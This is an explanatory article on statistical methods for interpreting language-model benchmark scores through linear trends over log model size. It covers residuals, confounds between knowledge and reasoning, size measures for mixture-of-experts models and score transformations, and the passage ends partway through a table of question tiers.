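# Using linear trends over model size to interpret benchmark results

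## What a trend line over model size is

A trend line over model size is a straight line fitted to the test scores of several language models, with model size on the horizontal axis. It shows how scores usually change with size. Suppose a model scores 56% on a new test named after a skill, and someone asks whether the score reflects that skill or only the knowledge that any model of that size has. The score alone isn't enough to tell, but comparing it with scores from other models of known size can help. If models of about the same size score much lower, something besides size has raised the score. If they also score about 56%, the result is ordinary for its size, though size may have brought knowledge, the skill itself, or some of each.

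*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on short passages in which one character puts an object somewhere and a second character moves it, sometimes while the first is away. A model passed if it expected the first character to look where that character would believe the object to be. The models averaged 56.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.7% for people. In a regression that controlled for training text and instruction tuning, accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with every tenfold increase in model size. A score of 56% on this test is therefore a better result for a model with one billion parameters than for one with thirty billion.

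### Models, benchmarks and sizes

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Model size, written N, is the number of parameters. The published sizes of the models in the studies below range from tens of millions of parameters to 2.8 trillion.

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, and the model stores facts in the process. World knowledge here means facts that a model recalls from its parameters, without search or documents. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. Instruction tuning then trains the base model to follow requests and hold a conversation.

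An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so its size is public. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases under the same name and generation, such as Qwen2.5 or Gemma 3. Models in a family typically share a pretraining method, as Trott and colleagues point out, but they can differ in more than size.

### The line and its parts

Because sizes differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, researchers usually put them on a logarithmic axis. The step from 1 to 10 billion parameters is then as long as the step from 10 to 100 billion. The trend line has the form

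score = intercept + slope × log10(N)

Least squares is the rule for choosing the intercept and the slope: of all possible lines, take the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope is the change in score that goes with ten times as many parameters, or the slope per tenfold. The intercept is the score on the line where log10(N) is zero, which is at one billion parameters if N is in billions. A residual is a model's score minus the score that the line gives for its size. How closely the points follow the line is the business of R²:

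R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the scores and their mean)

R² is the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. It equals 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when the line predicts scores no better than their average does. With size as the only predictor, R² is also the square of the correlation coefficient r, which some papers report instead.

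Real numbers make this easier to follow. Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, scored 23 models from seven families, from 135 million to 32.8 billion parameters, on questions that call for facts from memory. A least-squares fit to their published scores gives

score = 29.1 + 13.6 × log10(N in billions)

with an R² of 0.81. A model with 10 billion parameters should thus score about 42.7%. The two largest models in the set are almost the same size. OLMo 2 32B scored 57.8% where the line gives 49.6%, a residual of +8.2 points, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 42.9% where the line gives 49.7%, a residual of −6.8. An R² of 0.81 is high by the standards of this literature, and it is compatible with a gap of 15 points between two models of equal size.

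A slope depends on the base of the logarithm, so anyone comparing slopes between papers has to check the base. Collado-Montañez and colleagues use natural logarithms and a scale of 0 to 1, and their slope of 0.059 matches the 13.6 points above (0.059 × 2.303 × 100). *EuraGovExam* (2026), a benchmark of civil service exam questions, reports a slope of 16.8 points per unit of log(size) and an R² of 0.41, but doesn't state the base. The slope per tenfold increase in size is 16.8 points if the base is 10 and 38.7 if the logarithm is natural.

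*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers an explanation of why scores on factual questions follow a straight line when model size is on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy on equally obscure facts follows an S-curve as models get larger. It is near zero for small models, then climbs, then levels off. The climb comes at small sizes for well-known facts and at large sizes for obscure ones. A benchmark that mixes many levels of obscurity averages these shifted curves, and the average is close to straight over a wide range of sizes.

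The bends can show when the mix of questions is narrower. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. Across 16 models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, a straight line gave an R² of 0.794, but they preferred an S-shaped curve with a floor and a ceiling, which a straight line fits only in the middle. At the floor, models had almost nothing to recall. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same 1971 book with different years.

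### Three uses of the line

Researchers put the same line to three different uses, and evidence that supports one of them may do little for another.

Researchers most often use a trend line to explain why test scores rise with model size, attributing the rise to general capability and above all to world knowledge. Collado-Montañez and colleagues make this argument by comparing tests of factual recall with tests of linguistic competence (grammar, word meaning and paraphrase). Size accounted for 81% of the variation in factual recall but only about 50% in linguistic competence, and scores rose by about 13.6 and 6.7 points respectively with each tenfold increase in size. The researchers conclude that size has more to do with memorised facts than with command of language. The comparison supports that conclusion for their tests, but inferring that a new test measures knowledge because its scores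 rise with size requires further assumptions about what else grows with size.

Other researchers are interested in the residual of a single model. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports that four models with extra training on Taiwanese material score well above what their parameter counts predict on questions about everyday life in Taiwan. One such model with 4 billion parameters matched a general model with 70 billion on these questions but scored 20 points below it on professional examinations. The residual is informative here because the advantage appears only where the extra training should help.

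A residual on one test is harder to interpret without such a contrast. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) fitted S-shaped curves over model size to scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks, with R² between 0.12 and 0.52. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when calculated on the residuals, so removing size removed only part of what the tasks had in common. A model that beats the line on one task tends to beat it on others too, so a positive residual may come from better training overall and have little to do with the skill the test is named for.

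The line also serves for estimation, either backwards from a score to an unknown size or forwards from a size to a score that nobody has yet observed. Reading backwards means solving the equation for N:

log10(N) = (score − intercept) ÷ slope

When a model's size is estimated from its score, small errors in score become large errors in size. The line above would put Qwen2.5-32B, which scores 42.9%, at about 10 billion parameters, a third of its real size, and OLMo 2 32B, which scores 57.8%, at about 130 billion, four times its real size. Li designed a benchmark of 1,400 facts of varying obscurity to estimate size and fitted a line to 93 open-weight models, with an R² of 0.910, but the estimates for closed models, including GPT-5.5, are accurate only to within a factor of about three. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) similarly estimates size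 from how well models recall well-known texts.

Extrapolating the line to models larger than any in the sample assumes that the trend stays linear. At some size it must stop being linear, because the line eventually rises above 100%, the maximum possible score.

### Why open-weight and instruction-tuned models

The fit needs a size for every model, but the developers of most closed models do not publish one. *Beyond Questions (2026)* takes a common approach, fitting the line to ten open-weight models (r = 0.85) and plotting closed models at roughly guessed sizes without including them in the fit. Trott and colleagues give further reasons for preferring open-weight models. Outsiders rarely know how much text a closed model was trained on, or whether and how its developer tuned it, and they can hardly check whether the test questions were in its training data. A company can also withdraw a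 closed model, as happened to the one that an earlier version of their study used.

Limiting the trend line to open-weight models leaves out the strongest models. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested twelve recent models on Japanese finance exams and plotted the scores of the nine open-weight ones against size (r = 0.82, so an R² of about 0.67). All three closed models scored higher than all nine. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 83.4%, and the best closed one, Claude Fable 5, reached 95.8%. A line through the nine describes what open-weight developers have achieved at each size, and a closed model that scores above it may be larger, better trained, or both.

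Instruction-tuned models are the usual choice because a benchmark needs answers in a format that a program can grade. A model that doesn't follow the format loses points even when it knows the answer. In *OpenTWBench*, one model put its answer in the required box on only 67% of the everyday questions and 32% of the examination questions, which capped both scores. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) therefore samples instruction-tuned, open-weight models from six families.

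However, tuning can change a model's score without changing its size. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training after pretraining. Both have 2.8 trillion parameters, but Sugiura and colleagues measured a gain of 3.5 points. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that larger models keep their advantage on knowledge-heavy tests after such training. But developers tune their models differently, and the effects of those differences appear in the residuals or, if they correlate with size, in the slope.

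Researchers who don't need written answers can avoid this problem by using base models. Trott and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to two possible next words, which works for both base and tuned models. The 23 models in the worked example above appear, from their names, to be base models, so its slope may not hold for tuned models.

### The origin in scaling laws

The practice of plotting performance against the logarithm of model size comes from research on training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text. Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 trained series of models and found that loss falls smoothly as models and training sets grow. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the common form of this scaling law as L(N, D) =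 a/N^α + b/D^β + e, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from training runs. The models in such a series should differ only in size and number of training tokens, and *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) includes this condition in its definition of a scaled model family. Models in the families that companies release may differ in other ways too. Ruan and colleagues applied the approach to benchmarks and found that, within each family, a summary score over several benchmarks rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with R² above 0.9.

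Benchmark scores may not improve predictably with model size even when loss does. Loss is an average over every token in a text, most of them irrelevant to any given test, and it reflects small improvements in probability, whereas a benchmark score rises only when an answer changes from wrong to right. As models grow, their predictions can therefore improve steadily while their scores stay at chance, and the scores may then climb within a narrow range of sizes. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relation between loss and score in only 18 of them (39%). In the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise describes tasks on which performance improves, levels off or gets worse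 as models grow.

However, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that accuracy on several popular benchmarks can be predicted from the training budget. The two results are compatible because some tasks scale regularly and others do not, so what a study finds depends on which tasks it includes. How the models were trained also matters. According to the review in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, a condition that a line through models from several developers does not meet.

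The fits of Li and of Smith and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of factual recall follow a trend over model size. For any other test, researchers first need to establish the trend in their own set-up. Lourie and colleagues found that scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell with scale in one research group's experiments but followed a clean scaling law in another's.

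## What must hold for the line to isolate world knowledge

Larger models may store more facts, but they may also reason better, read more carefully or follow instructions more reliably, and each of these could raise a benchmark score. So even if larger models do store more facts, and models that store more facts do score higher, it doesn't follow that the slope of a trend line over model size comes from world knowledge.

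### One slope, several explanations

Let K stand for a model's knowledge and R for its reasoning, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose that the test score depends on both:

score = constant + b_K × K + b_R × R

The weight b_K is the number of points the score gains when knowledge rises by one point and reasoning stays the same. The weight b_R does the same for reasoning. If K and R each rise in a straight line with log10(N), the score does too, and its slope is

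slope = b_K × (rise in K per tenfold) + b_R × (rise in R per tenfold)

If each tenfold increase in size across a set of models adds 16 points of knowledge, 10 of reasoning and 12 on the test, the weights on knowledge (b_K) and reasoning (b_R) must satisfy 16 × b_K + 10 × b_R = 12. Infinitely many pairs of weights do. The table gives three of these pairs and two observations that would distinguish them.

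| Source of the slope | b_K | b_R | Slope per tenfold | Residual of a model with 8 points more knowledge than its size predicts | Slope if every question comes with the facts it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alone | 0.75 | 0 | 12 | +6 | 0 |
| Reasoning alone | 0 | 1.2 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Half from each | 0.375 | 0.6 | 12 | +3 | 6 |

The trend line is identical in all three cases. A high R² doesn't help distinguish them, because it only means that the points lie close to the line. Adding models doesn't help either if their knowledge and reasoning still rise together. The useful evidence comes from models whose knowledge is high for their size but whose reasoning isn't, or the reverse, or from an experiment that changes what a model has to know without changing the model.

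### The assumptions and how to check them

Someone who credits the whole slope to knowledge relies on five assumptions.

| Assumption | A way to check it |
|---|---|
| Size tracks knowledge | Give the same models a test of factual recall and plot those scores against size |
| Nothing else that matters for the score rises with size | Give the same models tasks that need no facts, or supply the facts with each question |
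| Training recipes are alike at every size | Compare the developers' accounts of data, training tokens, distillation and tuning |
| The relation is straight | Look for residuals that share a sign at both ends of the line and take the opposite sign in the middle |
| The test measures the same thing at every size | Compare the wrong answers of small and large models, and look for scores that no real ability would produce |

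Recipes often change between the sizes in a model series, and they differ even more between developers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that beats a Mistral model with 7 billion. The cause could be the training data, the architecture or the size.

A test may measure different things in models of different sizes, and this is easy to overlook. Collado-Montañez and colleagues, whose scores for 23 models appear in the worked example above, included a reading test called MultiRC, with questions about short paragraphs. A line through their MultiRC scores falls by 14.6 points per tenfold increase in model size. Three models with 1.7, 3.2 and 8.0 billion parameters, from two families, all scored exactly 57.2%, probably because they gave the same answer to every question. Qwen2.5-32B scored 13.8%, although it did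 well on the other reading tests. These scores don't measure reading comprehension, so a trend line through them has no useful interpretation.

### Why recall should rise with the logarithm of size

The best-supported of the five assumptions is that size tracks knowledge. Part of the support comes from experiments on how much a model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies, each with six attributes such as birth date, university and employer. They estimated that the models stored about 2 bits of this information per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. They also estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model storing 2 bits per parameter could hold more than the factual content of the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

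Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on random sequences of 100 binary digits instead of language and found a capacity of 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. The constants differ between the two experiments, but in both, capacity grows in proportion to size, so a model with ten times the parameters can hold about ten times as many facts.

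Capacity that grows in proportion to N produces a score that grows with log N because of the order in which models store facts and which facts the test asks about. The frequency of facts in text roughly follows a power law, with the k-th most common fact appearing in proportion to 1/k^α, where α is a constant near 1. Nguyen and colleagues gave their random sequences such frequencies, with α = 1, and the models memorised them roughly in order of frequency, most common first. A model with room for F facts therefore knows approximately the F most common ones.

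Now suppose that a test spreads its questions evenly over ten powers of ten, with as many questions about facts ranked 1 to 10 as about facts ranked 10 to 100, and so on. A tenfold increase in size moves F up by one power of ten. The model can then answer another tenth of the questions, and its score rises by 10 points whatever its starting size. If M is the rank of the rarest fact on the test,

share of questions answered ≈ log10(F) ÷ log10(M), with F proportional to N

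A different choice of questions gives a different curve. If the questions came at random from all M facts, the score would be F ÷ M, rising from 1% to 10% to 100% over two tenfold increases in F. If they came in proportion to how often each fact appears in text, the line would be straight only for α = 1. Smith and colleagues estimated α at 1.23 for the concepts in a catalogue of scholarly work. At that value, each tenfold increase in F would add only about 59% (10^−0.23) as many points as the one before. So for the line to be straight, the power law isn't enough, and the questions must also cover a wide range of obscurity, as Li arranged by sorting them into seven tiers.

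Smith and colleagues also found direct evidence that larger models recall items further down the list. They looked up the citation counts of the scholarly references that each model recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B.

The storage argument helps interpret scores on recall tests. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters scored 48.9% and 63.6% on a world knowledge benchmark, and warn against concluding that the larger model holds only 1.3 times as much knowledge. On a test with widely spread questions, a gain of 14.7 points is compatible with the larger model storing ten times as many facts.

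However, capacity only limits how much a model can know, and training determines how close the model comes to that limit. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of useless text with every useful one, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if those facts came up 100 times in training, but only by a factor of 1.3 if they came up 1,000 times. Smith and colleagues found differences of up to 0.23, on a quality scale from 0 to 1, between models of about the same size with different training. They describe their study as correlational because training data improve between model generations while sizes also change.

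### A steep trend with almost no facts

The storage argument gives no reason to think that other abilities stay constant as models grow, and there is good evidence that they don't. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, gave 25 open-weight models a task that requires almost no world knowledge. Four letters sit in four numbered boxes, and the prompt lists 2 to 24 swaps. The model writes down the boxes' contents after each swap, then gives the final arrangement.

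On problems with 24 swaps, where guessing gets 4.2% correct, the tuned Qwen3 models went from 2.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 99.7% at 14 billion. Gemma 3 went from 3.7% at 1 billion to 98.3% at 12 billion. The Qwen3 models all trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the amount of training text can't explain the trend in that family. The problems are about letters in boxes, so treating model size as a measure of knowledge would wrongly attribute Qwen3's 97-point gain to knowing more facts.

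This is one artificial task, and Xin tested no model above 14 billion parameters. But a single counterexample is enough to show that a test doesn't necessarily measure knowledge just because scores rise with model size. Many benchmark questions also require several steps of working, so the ability Xin measured could well contribute to the benchmarks' slopes.

### Contrasts between kinds of task

A stronger design compares the same models on tasks that need many facts and tasks that need few. Collado-Montañez and colleagues used this design in the study described above. They measured factual recall with TriviaQA (trivia questions, without documents) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Recall rose about twice as steeply with model size as linguistic competence did (slopes of 0.059 and 0.029 per unit of the natural logarithm of size).

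They also had a third group of tests, most of which put the relevant information in the prompt. This group is the more useful comparison here because it requires much less recall of facts but still requires understanding a passage. Fitting separate lines to their published scores gives a considerably different result.

| Tests | Slope per tenfold | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 13.6 | 0.81 |
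| Linguistic competence, average of the three below | 6.7 | 0.50 |
| Grammar | −0.1 | 0.00 |
| Word meaning | 5.2 | 0.34 |
| Sentence meaning (entailment and paraphrase) | 14.9 | 0.53 |
| Information in the prompt, all five tests | 6.5 | 0.54 |
| Information in the prompt, without MultiRC | 11.8 | 0.89 |

Scores on sentence meaning, which includes judging whether one sentence follows from another, rise slightly faster with model size than scores on factual recall. The average rise for linguistic competence is low mainly because grammar scores don't rise at all, and the smallest model, with 135 million parameters, already scores 79% on grammar. Without the faulty MultiRC results, scores on tests that provide information in the prompt rise almost as fast as those on factual recall and follow the line more closely.

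Points on different tests are not strictly comparable, since each test has its own floor and ceiling. Understanding a passage can also draw on background knowledge. Even so, the study supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. In these models, size matters little for grammar but a good deal for factual recall, sentence meaning and reading. This contrast does not isolate knowledge, because abilities other than recall have slopes just as steep.

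A cleaner comparison would ask each question twice, once alone and once with the necessary facts in the prompt. The difference between the two slopes would estimate how much recall contributes, although larger models may also be better at using the supplied facts.

### A knowledge score in place of size

Researchers can also measure knowledge directly and include it in the regression next to size:

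score = constant + b_K × (knowledge score) + c × log10(N)

Here c is the slope on size among models with equal knowledge scores. The regression works only to the extent that models of equal size differ in knowledge, and some do. In the data of Collado-Montañez and colleagues, OLMo 2 32B beats Qwen2.5-32B by 15 points on factual recall but trails it by 6 points on sentence meaning.

When fitted to all 23 models with sentence meaning as the score, this regression gives b_K = −0.03. At a given size, models that recall more facts do no better on sentence meaning. If knowledge alone produced the slope of 14.9, b_K would be about 1.1 (14.9 ÷ 13.6).

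However, the 95% interval for b_K runs from about −1.0 to +1.0, so the data are consistent with knowledge accounting for half of the slope, but not all of it. The true uncertainty is larger because models from the same family resemble each other. The interval is wide because the estimate depends on how far models fall from the line for factual recall, which is typically only about 4 points. A close fit between size and knowledge makes size look like a good stand-in for knowledge, but it also makes their effects hard to separate.

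If the knowledge score is a noisy measure of what a model knows, the regression underestimates b_K and leaves part of the effect of knowledge in c, where it looks like an effect of something else.

### Latent-variable models

A latent-variable model treats abilities as unobserved quantities and infers them from the pattern of right and wrong answers across many tests. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, fitted one to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models on six benchmarks. Each answer depends on a general ability G, which all six benchmarks share, and on an ability S specific to one benchmark:

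probability of a correct answer = σ(a_G × G + a_S × S − difficulty)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and the weights a_G and a_S vary by question. Hardy and colleagues then regressed each ability on log10(N), adjusting for the kind of tuning and for who submitted the model. The adjustment for submitters matters because many entries are variants of a few base models.

The slope for general ability was 1.05 on the model's own scale. The slope for the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge, was 0.52. The slopes specific to GPQA (hard science questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mixed set of puzzles) were 0.07 and −0.05. Because the slope specific to BIG-Bench Hard is near zero, nearly all of the rise in its scores with model size comes from general ability.

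They also asked how far each slope holds across groups of models, using the measure

reliability = slope² ÷ (slope² + variance of the slope between groups)

It was 0.97 for general ability but only 0.53 for a line through raw scores, whose slope varied with the benchmark, the architecture and the submitter. Hardy and colleagues note that the two figures are not exactly comparable because they come from different models of the data.

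Hardy and colleagues read the MMLU-Pro result as evidence that size drives gains on tests of knowledge. It is better evidence than a line through raw MMLU-Pro scores, because it removes what the benchmark shares with the other five. But it doesn't isolate knowledge. Facts that help on all six benchmarks count towards general ability, so knowledge may account for much of the slope of 1.05. The slope of 0.52 is for whatever is specific to MMLU-Pro, and its reliability is only 0.57. GPQA also requires many facts, but its specific slope is close to zero.

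Kearns used the same leaderboard, with 4,395 models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor model that did not include size found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks share. This factor correlated with log size (R² = 0.47), and Kearns argued that it was a proxy for size rather than an ability. Kearns's structured capabilities model instead lets size influence the abilities and replaces straight lines with S-curves. It finds three large factors instead of one dominant factor, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

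Kearns credits the inclusion of size with revealing the dominant factor, but a version with S-curves and without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The change in the curve's shape therefore seems to be the main reason the factor appeared.

The three factors still rise with model size (R² between 0.38 and 0.55), but at different points. The first covers tasks such as counting objects and reading simple tables, and the second covers sarcasm and causal judgement. The third covers long sequences of changes and is strong mostly in the largest models. None of them is a knowledge factor, so the results count against the assumption that only knowledge rises with size, although Kearns says that the statistical model does not support causal claims.

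In another experiment in the thesis, Kearns predicted the scores on each subtask from the other 18. The average squared error was 1.16 using abilities estimated from those subtasks and 3.56 using model size alone, so size leaves out much of the information that helps predict scores.

### Controlling for a result of the ability

Adding a control variable can make an analysis worse if the control depends on the ability that the test should measure. Suppose that reasoning alone produces the slope of 12 in the invented models. A researcher wants to control for knowledge and uses an academic exam, but the exam also requires reasoning. Its score is the average of K and R, and rises by 13 points per tenfold increase in model size.

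If models deviate from their knowledge and reasoning trend lines independently and by similar amounts, the regression gives the exam a weight of 1.2 and size a remaining slope of 12 − 1.2 × 13 = −3.6. The researcher would conclude that knowledge explains more than the whole trend, even though facts contribute nothing to the score.

Xin's main experiment shows the same danger in real data. It tested how far a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, the working it writes out. In the box task, Xin replaced one written step with a wrong but possible arrangement and counted how often the rest of the working and the answer followed from the false step. For the tuned Qwen3 models, this rate rose from 18% at 0.6 billion parameters to almost 100% at 14 billion. Across all 25 models, it correlated at r = 0.99 with the accuracy of the steps in unedited working.

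If a regression controlled for step accuracy, model size would explain almost none of the remaining variation. But step accuracy is part of the behaviour under study, because a model has to track the boxes correctly to carry a false step through to the answer. Size may also increase reliance by raising step accuracy, in which case controlling for it would remove a real effect of size.

Xin instead kept only the problems on which a model's own steps were correct up to the edit. Among the 12 models that could do the task reasonably well, reliance still rose with size (rank correlation 0.80). That comparison has a weakness too, because weaker models tend to get the easier problems right, so the remaining problems differ between models.

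For a test of reasoning, a safer control for knowledge is a set of short questions about single facts that require no calculation and have no long instructions. Researchers should choose it before they see which controls remove the slope.

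## Choosing the size measure and the score

Before fitting a trend line, researchers decide how to measure size, score the answers and run the models. These decisions can greatly change the slope. In Li's data on factual questions, discussed above, scoring the same answers by two different rules gives slopes of 16 and 43 points per tenfold increase in size.

### Total parameters, active parameters or compute

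In an ordinary, or dense, model, every parameter helps to process every token, so there is only one number to plot. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Total parameters are all the weights in the model, and active parameters are those that process a given token. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the relation between them, which in simplified form is

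active parameters = shared parameters + expert parameters ÷ s

where s is the number of experts divided by the number that are active for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones, so the choice of measure moves it a full tenfold step along the horizontal axis.

If models store facts across all their experts, total parameters should predict recall better than active parameters. Li compared the two measures on 41 mixture-of-experts models and found an R² of 0.67 for total parameters and 0.41 for active parameters. The slopes were almost identical (14.5 and 14.4 points).

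Critics of an earlier version of the study argued that active parameters span a narrow range, mostly 10 to 40 billion, which lowers R² even when the line predicts well. They measured the error in estimating a model's size from its score. The median error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones. The second factor is only 13% larger, but on the logarithmic scale of the fit the error is about a third larger. The newer R² values also give typical residuals about a third larger for active parameters (√(0.59 ÷ 0.33) ≈ 1.34). Total parameters are still the better measure for recall, but by less than the two R² values suggest.

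Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, scored 44.8% on Li's questions, between the dense Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters (43.6%) and 32 billion (46.6%). But on 256 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 93.75% for this model and 92.58% for the dense Qwen3-4B. The mathematics result is weak evidence because the difference is three problems and both models are close to the maximum score.

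Controlled training runs give better evidence that the right size measure depends on the skill. For *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues trained small mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 active for each token. With the number of active experts fixed, accuracy on trivia questions kept rising as they added experts. Accuracy on the mathematics problems in GSM8K rose only up to a point, after which more experts could lower it. That peak accuracy was higher for models with more active parameters.

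The choice of size measure matters when trying to isolate world knowledge. If the largest models in a sample are mostly mixtures of experts with few active parameters, recall could have a steeper slope than mathematics over total parameters simply because of how developers built those models.

The wrong size measure can also produce a false trend over time. With total parameters held constant, accuracy on Li's questions rose by 0.13 points per month of release date, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With active parameters held constant, it rose by 0.84 points per month, or about 10 per year. Newer models are more often mixtures of experts, which store more knowledge than their active parameter count suggests, so accuracy for a given size appears to improve over time when size is measured by active parameters.

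Even total parameters are not perfectly comparable between dense and mixture-of-experts models. Li's mixture-of-experts models scored 2 to 4 points higher than dense models with the same total. They were also larger on average, so the slope for all 93 models (15.9) is steeper than the slope for either the dense models (15.1) or the mixture-of-experts models (14.5).

Training compute, roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens, is the natural measure for studying how scores depend on the training budget. If every dense model in a sample trained on the same number of tokens, the slope per tenfold increase is the same for compute as for size. If tokens grow in proportion to size, a model ten times as large uses a hundred times the compute, so a slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in size becomes 6 points per tenfold increase in compute. Total parameters are the more direct measure for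 questions about stored facts.

### Chance, ceilings and the scale of the score

A model that guesses at random gets 25% on a test with four options per question. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* corrects for this with

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Correcting a multiple-choice score for guessing sets chance performance to 0 and keeps a perfect score at 100%. With four options, 25% becomes 0, 40% becomes 20% and 85% becomes 80%. The correction leaves R² unchanged but divides the slope by 0.75, so 12 points per tenfold increase in model size becomes 16. Without it, a multiple-choice test tends to look less dependent on size than a test with open answers. The study uses the average score of ten very small models as the chance level, rather than one divided by the number of options.

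Problems that are too easy or too hard also flatten the line. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Every model solved the same 17.3% of the problems, and no model solved another 9.8%. These problems contribute nothing to the slope, so a line through scores on the remaining 73% would be 1.37 times as steep.

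Plotting a score that can't go below 0 or above 100% on a different scale sometimes straightens its trend. The logit of a score p is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The table shows two invented patterns. Each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the odds by four in one pattern and halves the error rate in the other.

| Size in billions of parameters | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
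|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds multiply by four: score | 5.9% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94.1% |
| Logit of that score | −2.77 | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| Errors halve: score | 20% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| log10 of that error rate | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.70 | −1.00 | −1.30 |

If the odds of a correct answer quadruple at each step in model size, the score can rise by 14, 30, 30 and 14 points, but the logit rises by 1.39 every time. If the error rate halves at each step, the score can rise by 40, 20, 10 and 5 points, while the logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line. The logit therefore suits models that range from near the floor to near the ceiling, and log error suits models that all score well above the floor.

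*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* uses a third form, −log(accuracy) = A ÷ C^α, where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Under this form, accuracy follows a lopsided S-curve as compute grows. When accuracy is close to 1, −log(accuracy) almost equals the error rate, so the error rate falls by a nearly constant factor each time compute doubles.

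Converting scores to logits is often unnecessary. Between 20% and 80%, the S-curve in the table stays within 1.7 points of a straight line, and percentage points are easier to interpret. The logit also magnifies noise at the extremes. On a test with 100 questions, the step from 97 to 99 right answers is about as large in logits as the step from 50 to 75, and scores of 0% and 100% have no logit.

Using the logit also assumes a ceiling of 100%. If a tenth of the answer key is wrong, the real ceiling may be 90%, and the scores of 20%, 50%, 80% and 94.1% in the table become 18%, 45%, 72% and 84.7%. The logit then rises by 1.32, 1.15 and 0.77 instead of in equal steps. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with this by estimating an upper limit and a floor along with the S-curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also estimates an upper limit, and finds S-curves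 more stable than power laws for pass rates during reinforcement learning. But estimating each extra constant requires more models.

### The mix of questions

Li's seven tiers of obscurity show how much the slope depends on the questions in a test. The table gives the slope for each tier across the 93 open-weight models, in points per tenfold increase in model size, and the percentage scores of four of those models.

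| Tier | Example of what a question asks for | Slope | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Kimi K2 (1,000B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 7.2 | 87 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| 2 | Composer of the Enigma Variations | 14.4 | 60 | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| 3 | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 27.5 | 13 | 51 | 84 | 97 |
| 4 | Research field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel | 29.7 | 5 | 26 | 71 | 85 |
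| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 | 0 | 3 | 30 | 69 |
| 6 | Research field of the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt | 7.7 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 22 |
| 7 | Country of Tadekho Hill | 2.2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
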